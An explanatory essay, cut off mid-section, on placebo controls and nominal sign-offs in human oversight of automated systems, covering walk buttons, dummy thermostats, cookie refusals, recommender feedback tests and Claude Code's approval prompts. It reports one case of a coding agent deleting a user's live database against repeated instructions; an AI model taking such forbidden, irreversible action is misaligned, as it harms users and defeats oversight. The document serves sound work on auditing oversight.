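# Placebo controls and nominal sign-offs in human oversight of automated decisions

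## What makes a human control nominal

A human control over an automated decision is nominal if it exists in form but has little or no influence on outcomes. The control may be a button, a dial, an approval step or a signature, and the decision may be as small as the timing of a traffic light or as large as a ruling on a welfare claim. Laws and company policies rely on human controls to keep automated systems safe, so people often need to find out whether a particular control works, which is hard to tell from its appearance.

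Greg Perakes, who teaches heating and air-conditioning in Tennessee, once worked at a shop where one employee always complained of being hot. He and his colleagues installed a compressed-air thermostat for her and ran an air line to it, but the outlet tube ended inside a steel beam and wasn't connected to a valve. She could turn the dial and hear the air hiss, and nobody heard her complain again. Perakes told the story in 2003 to ACHR News, a trade paper that had asked visitors to its website whether they had ever installed a dummy thermostat. Of the 70 who answered, 51 said they had. People with a good story are the most likely to answer such a poll, so it shows that installers do this but not how often.

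Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. In its manual mode, the default on individual and team plans until August 2026, it waits for the user to click to approve before it runs a command or changes a file. After enough of these clicks, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

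When the shop employee adjusts the thermostat and the inattentive programmer clicks to approve a command, things go on as they would have anyway. The thermostat is a *placebo control*, a nominal control with no connection to the outcome, so using it changes nothing. However careful the employee was, she could not have cooled the shop with it unless someone rewired it. The programmer's click needed no such repair, because he could have stopped any of the commands by reading it and refusing. His click is a *nominal sign-off*, an approval that could stop or change a decision but that the person gives without any check that could lead to refusal. An *unread confirmation* is a nominal sign-off that covers a single action of an AI agent and that the user clicks without reading the request. In all these arrangements, the *reviewer* is the person whose job is to approve, refuse or correct the automated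 decision, whatever their title.

### Where placebo buttons come from

The best-documented placebo controls are New York's walk buttons, most of which originally worked. Luo (2004), in *For Exercise in New York Futility, Push Button*, traced them to about 1964 and the city's traffic commissioner, Henry Barnes. They typically stood where a busy road met a quiet one. The busy road kept its green light until a pedestrian pressed the button or a sensor detected a car on the side street, and the light changed about 90 seconds later. As traffic grew, cars on the side streets tripped the sensors all day anyway, and many of the buttons interfered with the computer timing that now kept the main roads moving. By the late 1980s the city had switched off most of the buttons but left their signs up.

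In 2004 more than 2,500 of the 3,250 surviving buttons did nothing. Removing them would have cost about $1 million, and a transport official told Luo that the city always had something better to spend the money on. Luo also reports that a spot check of more than 30 intersections found only one working button, when about seven would be expected from the official figures. The gap may be due to location, because the city had kept working buttons only at intersections where the walk signal never comes unless someone presses the button or a car arrives, and those are likely to be quiet places. CNN later reported that about 1,000 buttons remained, of which about 100 worked.

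A placebo control is often a leftover that nobody paid to remove, but sometimes it works for other users. Passengers in American lifts cannot make the doors close sooner with the "close door" button, an industry spokesman told CNN, because the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires the doors to stay open long enough for a person on crutches or in a wheelchair. Firefighters and maintenance workers can override the delay with a key or a code.

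Other buttons work only at certain hours. The BBC's *Does pressing the pedestrian crossing button actually do anything?* describes a crossing off Regent Street in London where, in mid-afternoon, pedestrians waited 105 seconds for the green man whether or not anyone had pressed the button. Between midnight and 7 a.m., the same button does stop the traffic. In Manchester, about 40% of the buttons need no pressing at busy times. But at Oxford Circus the lights skip the pedestrians altogether if nobody presses, and at a standalone crossing away from any junction the button turns the traffic light red. Most of London's crossing buttons do work, so a mid-afternoon test of the Regent Street button would not show that British crossings in general are fake.

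NYC DOT's *Accessible Pedestrian Signals* explains that pressing one of New York's newer crossing buttons produces a spoken "wait" and a slow beep, and that the button vibrates when the walk phase begins. Lincoln Square BID's *Accessible Pedestrian Signals in Lincoln Square* (2023), a notice from a neighbourhood business association, warns residents that these are not "call buttons". The device gives a blind pedestrian real control over information she needs, but it is a placebo for a sighted pedestrian in a hurry. Whether a control is nominal therefore depends on the outcome being considered, who is using the control and when, so a finding that "the button works" is incomplete without those details.

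### Three ways a control fails

A control can fail because it is not connected to the outcome, because the person is unable to use it well or not allowed to use it, or because the person does not use it.

A control can be nominal because it is disconnected from the system it appears to influence. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for options with which a person only seems to influence a system. Its examples are a malfunctioning stop button and a workplace that by default takes no account of what the person does. In the workplace example, nothing need be broken. If a caseworker's objections go to an inbox that no one opens, the control is a placebo even though all the equipment works. People may also hide a disconnection on purpose. Donald Prather, of an American contractors' association, told CNN that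 as a trainee he had to calibrate an office thermostat that was not connected to anything, and that his superiors had kept this from him so that he would be more convincing.

Much of what goes wrong in offices and hospitals happens because reviewers are unable to exercise control. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where the reviewer of an ostensibly supervised system lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment, usually for want of time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. Sometimes the reviewer is looking at the wrong thing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's general plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one command. Reviewers can also effectively lack permission to override a system even when no rule forbids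 it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand if they doubt they could justify changing it.

A control can also be nominal when the reviewer has the time, information and authority to check decisions but approves them with little or no scrutiny. A common cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking it oneself. This is not simply laziness, because when a system is nearly always right, it is sensible to use the time for something else. If nothing bad follows, this becomes a habit. Psychologists have called the result "learned carelessness", a term that Sterz and colleagues adopt.

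It is hard to distinguish an overseer who cannot do the job from one who does not, and a good deal of blame depends on the difference. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. They count this as a loss of self-control caused by the job, though it looks like neglect from outside. Users of AI agents are in a similar position because they have their own work to finish while they supervise, and the agent generates intermediate steps faster than anyone could meaningfully review them, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Blaming such a user for not reading a prompt may put the fault in the wrong place even if the user didn't read it, and telling users to concentrate will not help if they have four seconds per request.

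One failure can also conceal another. Nobody finds out that a stop button is dead while nobody ever presses it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues turn the same difficulties into a positive test. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button; for a tool that ranks university applicants, the power to disregard the ranking and report problems may be enough.
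- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on a course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can defeat this, as can crushing boredom.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person actually wants to reduce the risk, and weighs other people's interests properly in doing so.

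The four conditions roughly match the three kinds of failure. The user of a disconnected control lacks causal power. A reviewer who is unable to do the job usually lacks epistemic access or self-control, and one who could check but doesn't make the effort lacks fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues decline to say how much of each is enough. By "effective" they mean effective enough for the setting. An auditor must therefore judge each case, but she can use the conditions to decide what to look for.

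A control can fail this test without being nominal. In one of their examples, a racist supervises a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. His oversight is ineffective because he adds to the risk he should reduce, but it isn't nominal, because he changes many outcomes. Evidence that a reviewer has influence therefore does not show that the influence does any good.

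### Felt authority and causal influence

*Felt authority* is a person's belief or feeling that their input decides what happens. It is distinct from *causal influence*, which is the difference their input makes to outcomes, compared with what would have happened without it.

The right comparison for that second definition is with the same process minus the human step, because a company that abolished the approval step would be unlikely to leave its software frozen; it would let the commands run. Comparing it with a process in which the programmer never clicks, and so no command runs, can make the click look all-important. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the user approves every one. Ten harmful actions go through, just as they would have without the approval step, so the user has had no influence on what the agent did, apart from slowing it down.

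The less familiar mismatch is influence without any feeling of authority, as at some London pedestrian crossings. TfL (2014), the city's transport authority, announced trials of cameras that count the people waiting at a crossing and lengthen the green phase when there are many. TRL's *Pedestrian SCOOT System* reports that the changes needed to vary crossing times in this way were added to London's signal-control software. A person waiting at such a crossing helps to set the lights and probably doesn't know it. TfL was also developing a way to cancel the request of a pedestrian who presses the button and then leaves, so walking away would also affect the lights.

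| | Real causal influence | Little or no causal influence |
|---|---|---|
| **The person feels in charge** | A pedestrian presses the button at a standalone British crossing, and the traffic light turns red | The shop employee turns her dial and hears air hiss inside a beam |
| **The person does not feel in charge** | A pedestrian waits in a crowd at a London crossing, and a camera's count lengthens the green phase | A New Yorker ignores a walk button that she knows to be dead |

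Claude Code users can click "don't ask again" or write a rule that allows a whole class of commands in advance. One such decision may allow hundreds of later commands, long after the user has forgotten making it. Users might well say they had no control over any one of those commands.

Reviewers' answers about whether they have the final say are therefore weak evidence of whether they do, whether they answer yes or no. The feeling of control that a placebo produces also may not last. Dan Int-Hout, an engineer at an air vent manufacturer, told ACHR News that people eventually work out that a thermostat is a dummy, though one installer told the same paper that a dummy he mounted beside the real thermostat in 1987 had ended the service calls and, as far as he knew, was still there.

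### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of human oversight use terms like "human in the loop" loosely. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three separate traditions: aviation, where the human prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises force; and machine learning, where the human may do no more than label data. A vendor who promises a human in the loop could mean any of these roles.

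*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a cleaner definition based on cause and effect. A person is *in the loop*, like a gate, if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is *on the loop*, like a switch, if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. The paper illustrates the difference with two neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation. On one step, the computer acts if the human approves. On the next, it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. The scale treats this as one more increment of machine authority, but the change means that a human's silence now allows the action instead of blocking it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person *over the loop*, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance, and who therefore sees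 harm to individuals late.

Under Baum and Laux's definition, every mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop, even if that person signs without reading. They conclude that being in the loop does not guarantee oversight, which they define as an on-the-loop role for someone who is prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A conscientious approver does protect people, and Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles. But they warn that someone who must act for the process to continue is part of that process and may lose the distance needed to criticize it. A placebo button provides neither role, because the process does not depend on it and pressing it does not change the outcome.

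### Rare refusals and other uses of a signature

A reviewer who seldom says no is not necessarily nominal. The *override rate* is the share of automated recommendations or requests that reviewers refuse or change. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong or dangerous items that they refuse or correct. Suppose ten of the agent's 1,000 proposed actions are harmful. A careful reviewer who refuses exactly those ten has an override rate of 1% and a catch rate of 100%. A bored reviewer who refuses ten at random has the same override rate but an expected catch rate of 1%. Kasneci and Kasneci observe that near-universal approval may reflect a good model or a ceremonial review, and that the two should not be confused. A tester can help tell them apart with a *planted error*, a known wrong or dangerous item that the tester puts in front of the reviewer after disabling its effect.

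A reviewer who has never refused anything may still be doing the job. Baum and Laux discuss an overseer who watches attentively and does not intervene because nothing is wrong. She changed no output, but she would have refused a defective one. Causal influence therefore has to include what the reviewer would do with bad cases, and a month without bad cases provides little evidence of that.

A signature may also serve purposes other than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles that a person in an automated process may fill, including correcting the machine, slowing the process down, protecting the dignity of the person being judged, and giving the law somebody to hold accountable. Deterrence also belongs on such a list, because an official who knows that a named colleague must sign may never submit the worst requests. A log of refusals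 would not record that effect. A sign-off that is nominal as a check can still be worth keeping, provided that the people responsible for it state which purpose it serves.

Accountability is the role most open to abuse. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. A signer who had none of these can still take the blame, a position *Humans in the Loop* calls the "moral crumple zone". It also describes "stand-in" roles, in which the human's presence serves as proof that somebody has dealt with the risks of automation, whether or not that human has any power. Outsiders who mistake a stand-in for a check will struggle to reach *appropriate trust*, which is trust that matches the reliability of the whole system, including the human check.

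## Checking that the person's answer can change the outcome

An auditor can check in two steps whether a control affects the outcome. She first traces on paper what follows each answer the person could give, then operates the control and compares the result with what happens when nobody operates it. Tracing comes first because it takes little effort and shows her which answers would be dangerous to test on a live system. Both steps test for what Sterz and colleagues call causal power but not for their other three conditions, so a control can pass both and still collect only nominal sign-offs.

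### Tracing each answer on paper

The trace starts with a list of everything the person could do, including doing nothing, because an approval screen with two buttons usually allows more than two answers.

| The person's answer | What the auditor traces |
|---|---|
| Approve | Whether the action was waiting for the approval or had already started |
| Refuse | Whether the system drops the action, tries it again later or reaches the same result by another route |
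| Correct | Whether later steps use the corrected value or the original |
| No reply | Whether a timer turns silence into approval |
| Stop everything | Which jobs keep running |

For each possible answer, whoever is checking needs to know who receives it, what can later ignore or reverse it, whether the action has already happened by the time it arrives, and whether the person is actually allowed to give it. The program's settings and the staff instructions are better evidence than a vendor's diagram, which will seldom settle these questions.

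Sometimes the answer goes to someone who is free to disregard it. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school exam grades based on each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's institutions. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society also offered to help review the algorithm, but encountered non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Advisers without power can still persuade, so an auditor should ask for a case in which the group's advice changed something, and not accept a list of its distinguished members instead.

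Reversals are harder to spot because the control works at first. Suppose a caseworker corrects a claimant's income, and that night an automatic import from the tax office restores the old figure. She saw her correction appear on the screen and has no reason to look again.

Baum and Laux argue that the timing of a review matters because the person must be able to intervene before the decision takes effect, however long that takes. If an agency holds a batch of decision letters for a week until someone has reviewed them, the reviewer can still stop any of them. If it sends the letters and has them reviewed an hour later, the reviewer can only influence future letters. Some harms happen before even a seemingly prompt review. The EDPS gives the example of a system that picks out people for the police to arrest and search. Officers may release a suspect after a human assessment, but only after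 they have already arrested him.

Finally, the person may be able to override the system but have orders not to. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but the EDPS reports that in some places local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Inspecting the software would not reveal such a prohibition, so the auditor has to interview the advisers, preferably without their managers.

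### The real-query test

A trace can turn up dozens of points where a person's input enters a system, and many of them don't matter. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a formal test for finding those that do. They borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. An oracle machine is a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to something outside itself, and continues with whatever answer comes back. In this test the questions go to a person, who isn't assumed to answer correctly or even consistently.

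A question to the person is a *real query* if there are at least two possible answers, a and b, for which S(a) ≠ S(b), where S(a) is the set of outputs the system could still produce after answer a. If her answer changes only which screens she sees, the query is not real. Halting the system does not count as an output, so the power to stop it does not make a query real.

Chiodo and colleagues use the number of real queries to distinguish three set-ups, and illustrate them with a program that plans car journeys:

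- *Trivial monitoring*: the system contains no real queries, and the person can only let it proceed or stop it. The driver enters a start and a destination, the planner shows one route, and she takes it or leaves it.
- *Endpoint action*: the system makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. The planner shows several routes, with labels such as "fastest" or "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one.
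- *Involved interaction*: the system makes more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver types that she wants to visit her sibling. The planner asks when she is travelling, what she needs to bring and whether anyone is coming along, and each question may depend on the answers before it. It may end by suggesting the train, or a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

"Trivial" is an unfortunate word for the stop-only set-up. Chiodo and colleagues themselves call stopping the machine a "crucial safety role", and for many automated decisions it is the role that matters most. Someone who can only refuse a deletion can still save the files. Failing the real-query test therefore doesn't make a working stop nominal.

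They recommend involved interaction where possible, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing and gives the person a chance to correct it. After a long exchange, however, it is hard to tell whose contribution caused a failure. Asking the person many questions also doesn't guarantee them much influence. Twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance are equivalent to a single choice from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) options, though the questions are easier for a person to answer.

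An auditor who applies the test one screen at a time can go wrong, because whether a question matters can depend on the rest of the process. In an example from the same paper, a program has to guess n, the sum of two unknown whole numbers, m and k. It first asks whether m is even. This query is not real, because k could be anything and so the answer by itself rules out no value of n. The program then asks whether k is even, and this query is real because the two answers together settle whether n is even. If the program had skipped the question about m, the answer about k would have ruled out nothing either.

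When a system passes the test, the auditor still has to check that a refusal stops the action and that the question needed human judgment. A system that did the opposite of whatever the person chose would pass, because her answers would still change the output. A system that asked her for the sum of one and one and used her answer would also pass, though she would contribute no judgment.

The definition also considers only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. Suppose a click halves the chance that a website will show someone a certain kind of video. The click plainly has some causal influence, but it would fail the test because every video remains possible. For systems with an element of chance, the auditor has to measure how much the person's answer changes the probability of each outcome.

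### Constitutive and corrective involvement

The auditor should also establish what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux call a person's involvement *constitutive* when she is in the loop, because the process waits for her, and *corrective* when she is on the loop, because it does not. If a vendor says that a person must approve every payment, the auditor can test whether an unanswered payment waits indefinitely. If it goes out anyway, the involvement is corrective, and payments have been going out without approval whenever the reviewer was away.

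This distinction is independent of the real-query test. A compulsory signature on a yes-or-no form is constitutive, but it is also trivial monitoring, because the signer cannot shape what she signs. A supervisor who can rewrite any automated letter in the hour before it goes out is in a corrective position, but still answers a real query. A vendor who has shown that the human is essential to the process has therefore not shown that the human can change the result, or vice versa.

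The classification also depends on which decision the auditor is examining. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless she objects. Her role is constitutive for lane changes and corrective for routes. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to intervene, though she may have been able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. An audit of "the driver's control over the car" would mix these cases together, so it's better to audit one decision at a time.

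### Refusing test items and pressing stop

To test a control safely, the tester needs something harmless to refuse, such as the deletion of an empty file or a payment of one penny to an account she owns. She submits several identical items, approves some, refuses some and leaves some unanswered. She then checks the file or the bank balance, because a "request refused" message shows only that the screen received her click. If the refused items end up the same as the approved ones, the control is a placebo for that kind of item. She should use an ordinary reviewer's account, since an administrator's refusal may have more effect. She should also repeat the test at different times of day, since a control may work only at night, like the crossing button off Regent Street.

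A single refused payment that goes out anyway proves that the control can fail, but showing that it rarely fails takes many trials. If the system blocks all n payments that the reviewer refuses in a test, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n. After 20 successful refusals, the system could still be letting through as many as 14% of refused payments. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 successful refusals, and the limit applies to real payments only if the test payments resemble them.

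A stop control needs to be tested in a drill, because a stop that comes too late is useless. The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car in Arizona in March 2018 shows what the drill should time. According to Chiodo and colleagues, who draw on the official investigation, the car's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept misclassifying her and did not predict a collision until 1.5 seconds before impact. The human driver got her first warning with 0.2 seconds left, which is about as long as a person takes to react, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. She had been looking down since six seconds before impact, so the late warning wasn't the only failure.

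A drill that began when the driver touched the brake would have missed most of this. The tester should start timing when the trouble starts, and record separately how long the warning takes to reach the person, how long the person takes to act, and how long the system takes to come to rest. The person should not know when the drill is coming. For software, coming to rest includes the jobs already in the queue. The tester should also check what state the stop leaves behind, because a half-completed bank transfer may be worse than a completed one.

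### Randomised tests of YouTube's and TikTok's buttons

When outcomes vary by chance, pressing a button once can't show whether the button has an effect. Someone who clicks "Not interested" on a video about horror films and sees another one the next day doesn't know how many she would have seen without clicking. Randomly assigning people or accounts to press the button or not, and then comparing the groups, can show whether pressing it makes a difference.

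Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback controls in an audit it published in 2022. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the extension randomly assigned the volunteers to five groups. In four of them, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In the control group, the button sent nothing.

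The control group had a placebo control because people who bother to reject videos may watch different things from people who don't, so a fair comparison needs people who reject videos in both groups. Research assistants examined about 40,000 pairs of videos, each made up of one that a volunteer had rejected and one that YouTube later recommended to the same volunteer. If the two were too similar, they counted the later video as a bad recommendation. The best of the four signals prevented 43% of the bad recommendations expected from the control group's rate, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

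YouTube's buttons performed much better in another experiment from the same year. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used 140 automated accounts instead of volunteers. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as the American political right, and then spent 40 rounds trying to remove that topic from its recommendations using a single method. A comparison group only refreshed the homepage.

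| Signal to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for recommended ones |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The "Not interested" figures, 11% and 88%, can both be right. The automated accounts rejected one topic up to 40 times in a row and watched nothing in between. Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button when they chose and otherwise used YouTube as usual, perhaps watching videos much like those they had rejected. These habits should not favour one randomly assigned group over another, but they can weaken the effect of pressing the button. Liu and colleagues also measured a topic's share of the top ten recommendations, while Mozilla counted similar pairs. The 88% is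 probably closer to what a determined user can achieve on the homepage, and the 11% to what an ordinary user gets.

The effect of these signals also depends on where the recommendations appear. None of the methods that Liu and colleagues tried significantly reduced recommendations of the topic beside a playing video, and Mozilla also found the signals somewhat weaker there than on the homepage. A user who rejects a topic on the homepage may therefore keep seeing it elsewhere on the site.

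Whether a button works also depends on what its label leads people to expect. "Not interested" is vague, but "Don't recommend channel" sounds like an order. In Mozilla's control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the channel of the rejected video. Among volunteers whose button sent "Don't recommend channel", the figure was about 0.1%. That is a large effect if the button expresses a preference, but an order should have reduced the figure to zero. Mozilla could not rule out, however, that some volunteers had gone back to the channel themselves. A button also can't help people who don't know it exists, and in a survey of American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44% did not know about "Not interested".

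YouTube may have changed since 2022, but a newer audit of TikTok reached a similar result with a neater method. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a viewing history on one account and copied it to others by replaying the app's network traffic. Because the copies started with the same history, later differences between them were due to what each account did next, plus chance. In a test with cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account that had never shown any interest in cooking.

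The researchers then ran fifteen longer trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, "Not Interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did. They also had some accounts stop objecting and start watching the topic again. The topic came back in five of the fifteen trials after "Not Interested" and in eleven after skipping. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse and worry about users who are trying to give up gambling videos. But a user who becomes interested in cooking again may want her feed to reflect that. An auditor can't call the result a pass or a failure until she has decided how long a refusal should last.

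### Tests of cookie refusals

Cookie banners ask for a yes or no before a website tracks its visitor, and researchers can check automatically whether a no stops the tracking. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, checked 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Of those that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably collected the visitor's data after a refusal.

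That figure doesn't show whether refusing is better than accepting or ignoring the banner. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) compared all three. In May 2026, the researchers' automated browser tried 3,000 websites from the UK and loaded 2,061, of which 1,058 showed a banner. A third of the banners had no direct way to refuse. The browser visited each site once without clicking anything, once to accept and once to refuse. The researchers wiped its memory between visits and recorded its network traffic, waiting an extra minute each time for slow trackers.

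Clicking "accept" increased tracking about fivefold on average. Clicking "refuse" barely changed it, with a mean of 44.5 tracking requests afterward against 43.4 before any click. Tracking rose after the refusal on 62% of the 602 sites in this comparison. The small change in the mean is a better guide than that percentage, because about half the sites would show a rise even if refusals had no effect and the counts merely fluctuated.

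So clicking "refuse" results in much less tracking than accepting, but almost the same amount as ignoring the banner. Visitors who expect it to stop the tracking are mostly wrong, since it mostly just keeps the tracking from getting worse. Some of the remaining tracking is legal, because in February 2026 the UK exempted some low-risk cookies from consent, including those that a site uses to improve its own service.

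The problem arises largely because tracking starts before the visitor answers. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) examined browsers that already held tracking cookies from earlier browsing, as most people's do. Sites received some of these cookies as soon as the page opened. Refusing triggered no additional cookies, but after a refusal and a reload, sites on average stopped sending only about 25% of the cookies they had been sending before the click. A test that starts with an empty browser will miss this, so testers should test a control under the conditions in which people use it.

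### Enforced and merely instructed confirmation

A rule that an AI agent must ask before it acts can take two forms that look the same on the screen. Software may enforce the rule by holding each command the agent sends to its tools until the user approves it. Or the rule may be only a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "ask before you delete anything". The agent can then delete things without asking, and the user depends on the underlying language model to follow the instruction every time.

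In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. By his public account, the agent deleted his live database after he had repeatedly told it to change nothing without his permission. His instruction had not removed the agent's access to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was introducing an automatic separation between development and live databases, a software restriction that does not depend on the agent following instructions.

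An auditor can tell the two forms apart by finding where the rule is written. If it appears only in the prompt or in an instruction file the agent reads, nothing enforces it. To confirm this, she can set the agent up on a spare machine with dummy data, remove the instruction, tell the agent to go ahead without asking, and request a deletion. If the command still waits for a click, the software is enforcing the rule. She should then request the same deletion another way, such as through a script the agent writes and runs, because the software may require approval for one tool but not another.

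A hundred test runs in which the system waits for confirmation are weaker evidence if it has only been instructed to wait than if software enforces the rule. When software enforces it, the auditor can also read the code that blocks the command. Otherwise she has only the runs, and a longer conversation or an unusual request may produce behaviour that none of them contained. Even when software enforces the confirmation, the system can execute a different action from the one the person approved.

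## What approval records can and cannot show

A reviewer may never consider refusing, even when a refusal would reliably stop the action. Most approval systems already log who approved what and when, so an auditor can look for nominal sign-offs without running a test. From the log, the auditor can often prove that a careful check did not happen, but can almost never prove that one did, because a reviewer who opens a file for two minutes without reading it leaves the same entries as one who reads it.

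The auditor should first remove entries for approvals that no person gave. If a timer approves items when nobody responds, or a rule approves some items in advance, the log may list those items as "approved" alongside the ones a person approved.

| What the log holds | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | A high catch rate, if refusals are much rarer than the machine's errors | Whether the reviewer refused the right items |
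| Time per decision | Reading the file, if the time is too short | What the reviewer did with a longer time |
| Spread between reviewers | A shared standard, if reviewers with similar cases refuse very different shares | Which of them is right |
| Change over a shift | Steady attention, if refusals fall while the mix of cases stays the same | Whether the attention was ever good enough |
| Recorded reasons | A blind click, if the reason mentions a fact found only in the file | Whether it was the real reason |
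| Fields opened | Catching an error that is visible only in a field nobody opened | Whether the reviewer read what she opened |

### Comparing refusals with the machine's errors

An override rate means little until the auditor knows how often the machine is wrong, because it mixes good refusals with bad ones:

r = e·h + (1 − e)·f

Here r is the override rate, e is the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, h is the catch rate, and f is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer refuses. The first term covers the good refusals and the second covers the bad ones.

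If a program that assesses benefit claims sends an office 1,000 recommendations a week and 50 of them are wrong, a perfect reviewer refuses those 50 and nothing else, which is a refusal rate of 5%. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 5% of the recommendations at random has the same refusal rate, but on average he catches only 2.5 of the 50 errors and refuses 47.5 correct recommendations.

An override rate well below the error rate is more informative. Since f cannot be negative, h is at most r/e. If a reviewer in this office refuses only 1% of recommendations, she catches at most 20% of errors, and she reaches 20% only if all her refusals are right. A high override rate doesn't guarantee a high catch rate unless the reviewer refuses nearly everything.

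Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes this comparison as an indicator of whether human oversight works, and says that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". That is right if the record is long enough. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a run of 20 contains no errors 36% of the time, so 20 approvals in a row are unremarkable. The chance that a perfect reviewer would approve every recommendation falls below 5% after about 60.

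The auditor has to estimate the error rate from something other than the reviewer's own refusals, or the comparison is circular. One way is to draw a random sample of recommendations as they stood before review and ask a qualified person to decide the same cases without seeing what the machine recommended. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 20 of 400 recommendations turn out to be wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 8%. A reviewer who refuses 1% of recommendations could then catch at most between about 13% and 33% of the errors, depending on the true rate. In some jobs, such as hiring, qualified people may also disagree about what counts as an error.

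The same person can re-decide the refusals. If a share q of them were right, then h = q·r/e. All 50 of the perfect reviewer's refusals would be right, but only two or three of the random reviewer's would be. Re-deciding 50 files takes an afternoon and can therefore distinguish two reviewers with identical override rates.

### Anthropic's 97%

In August 2026 Anthropic took the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users click by reflex. But the company also thinks that most prompts concern safe, routine commands. If 3% of the commands deserved refusal, perfectly attentive users would have approved 97% of them, and they would have approved more if fewer deserved refusal. Without knowing how many commands deserved refusal, we can't tell from the approval rate whether users caught all of the bad ones, some of them or none.

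Anthropic contrasts the commands with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which shows that they are willing to turn the agent down. The rejection rate is weaker evidence that they approve commands without checking them carefully. A plan contains choices about how to do the work, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to get a better one, while users have little to disagree with in a command that lists the files in a folder.

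The logged prompts are also unrepresentative, because users had switched many others off. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for such commands or used a mode that skips the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

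This selection could bias the 97% approval rate in either direction. If people mostly exempt safe commands, the remaining prompts are riskier than average and the high rate is more worrying. If the least careful people skip the prompts altogether, the users who still see them are more careful than average.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show how individual users behave. A 3% rate could mean that every user refuses 3% of their prompts, or that one in ten refuses 30% and the rest refuse none. Anthropic published the figure to explain why it was making an automatic checker the default. Its stronger evidence for that change comes from an experiment in which it planted dangerous commands.

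### The least time an honest check could take

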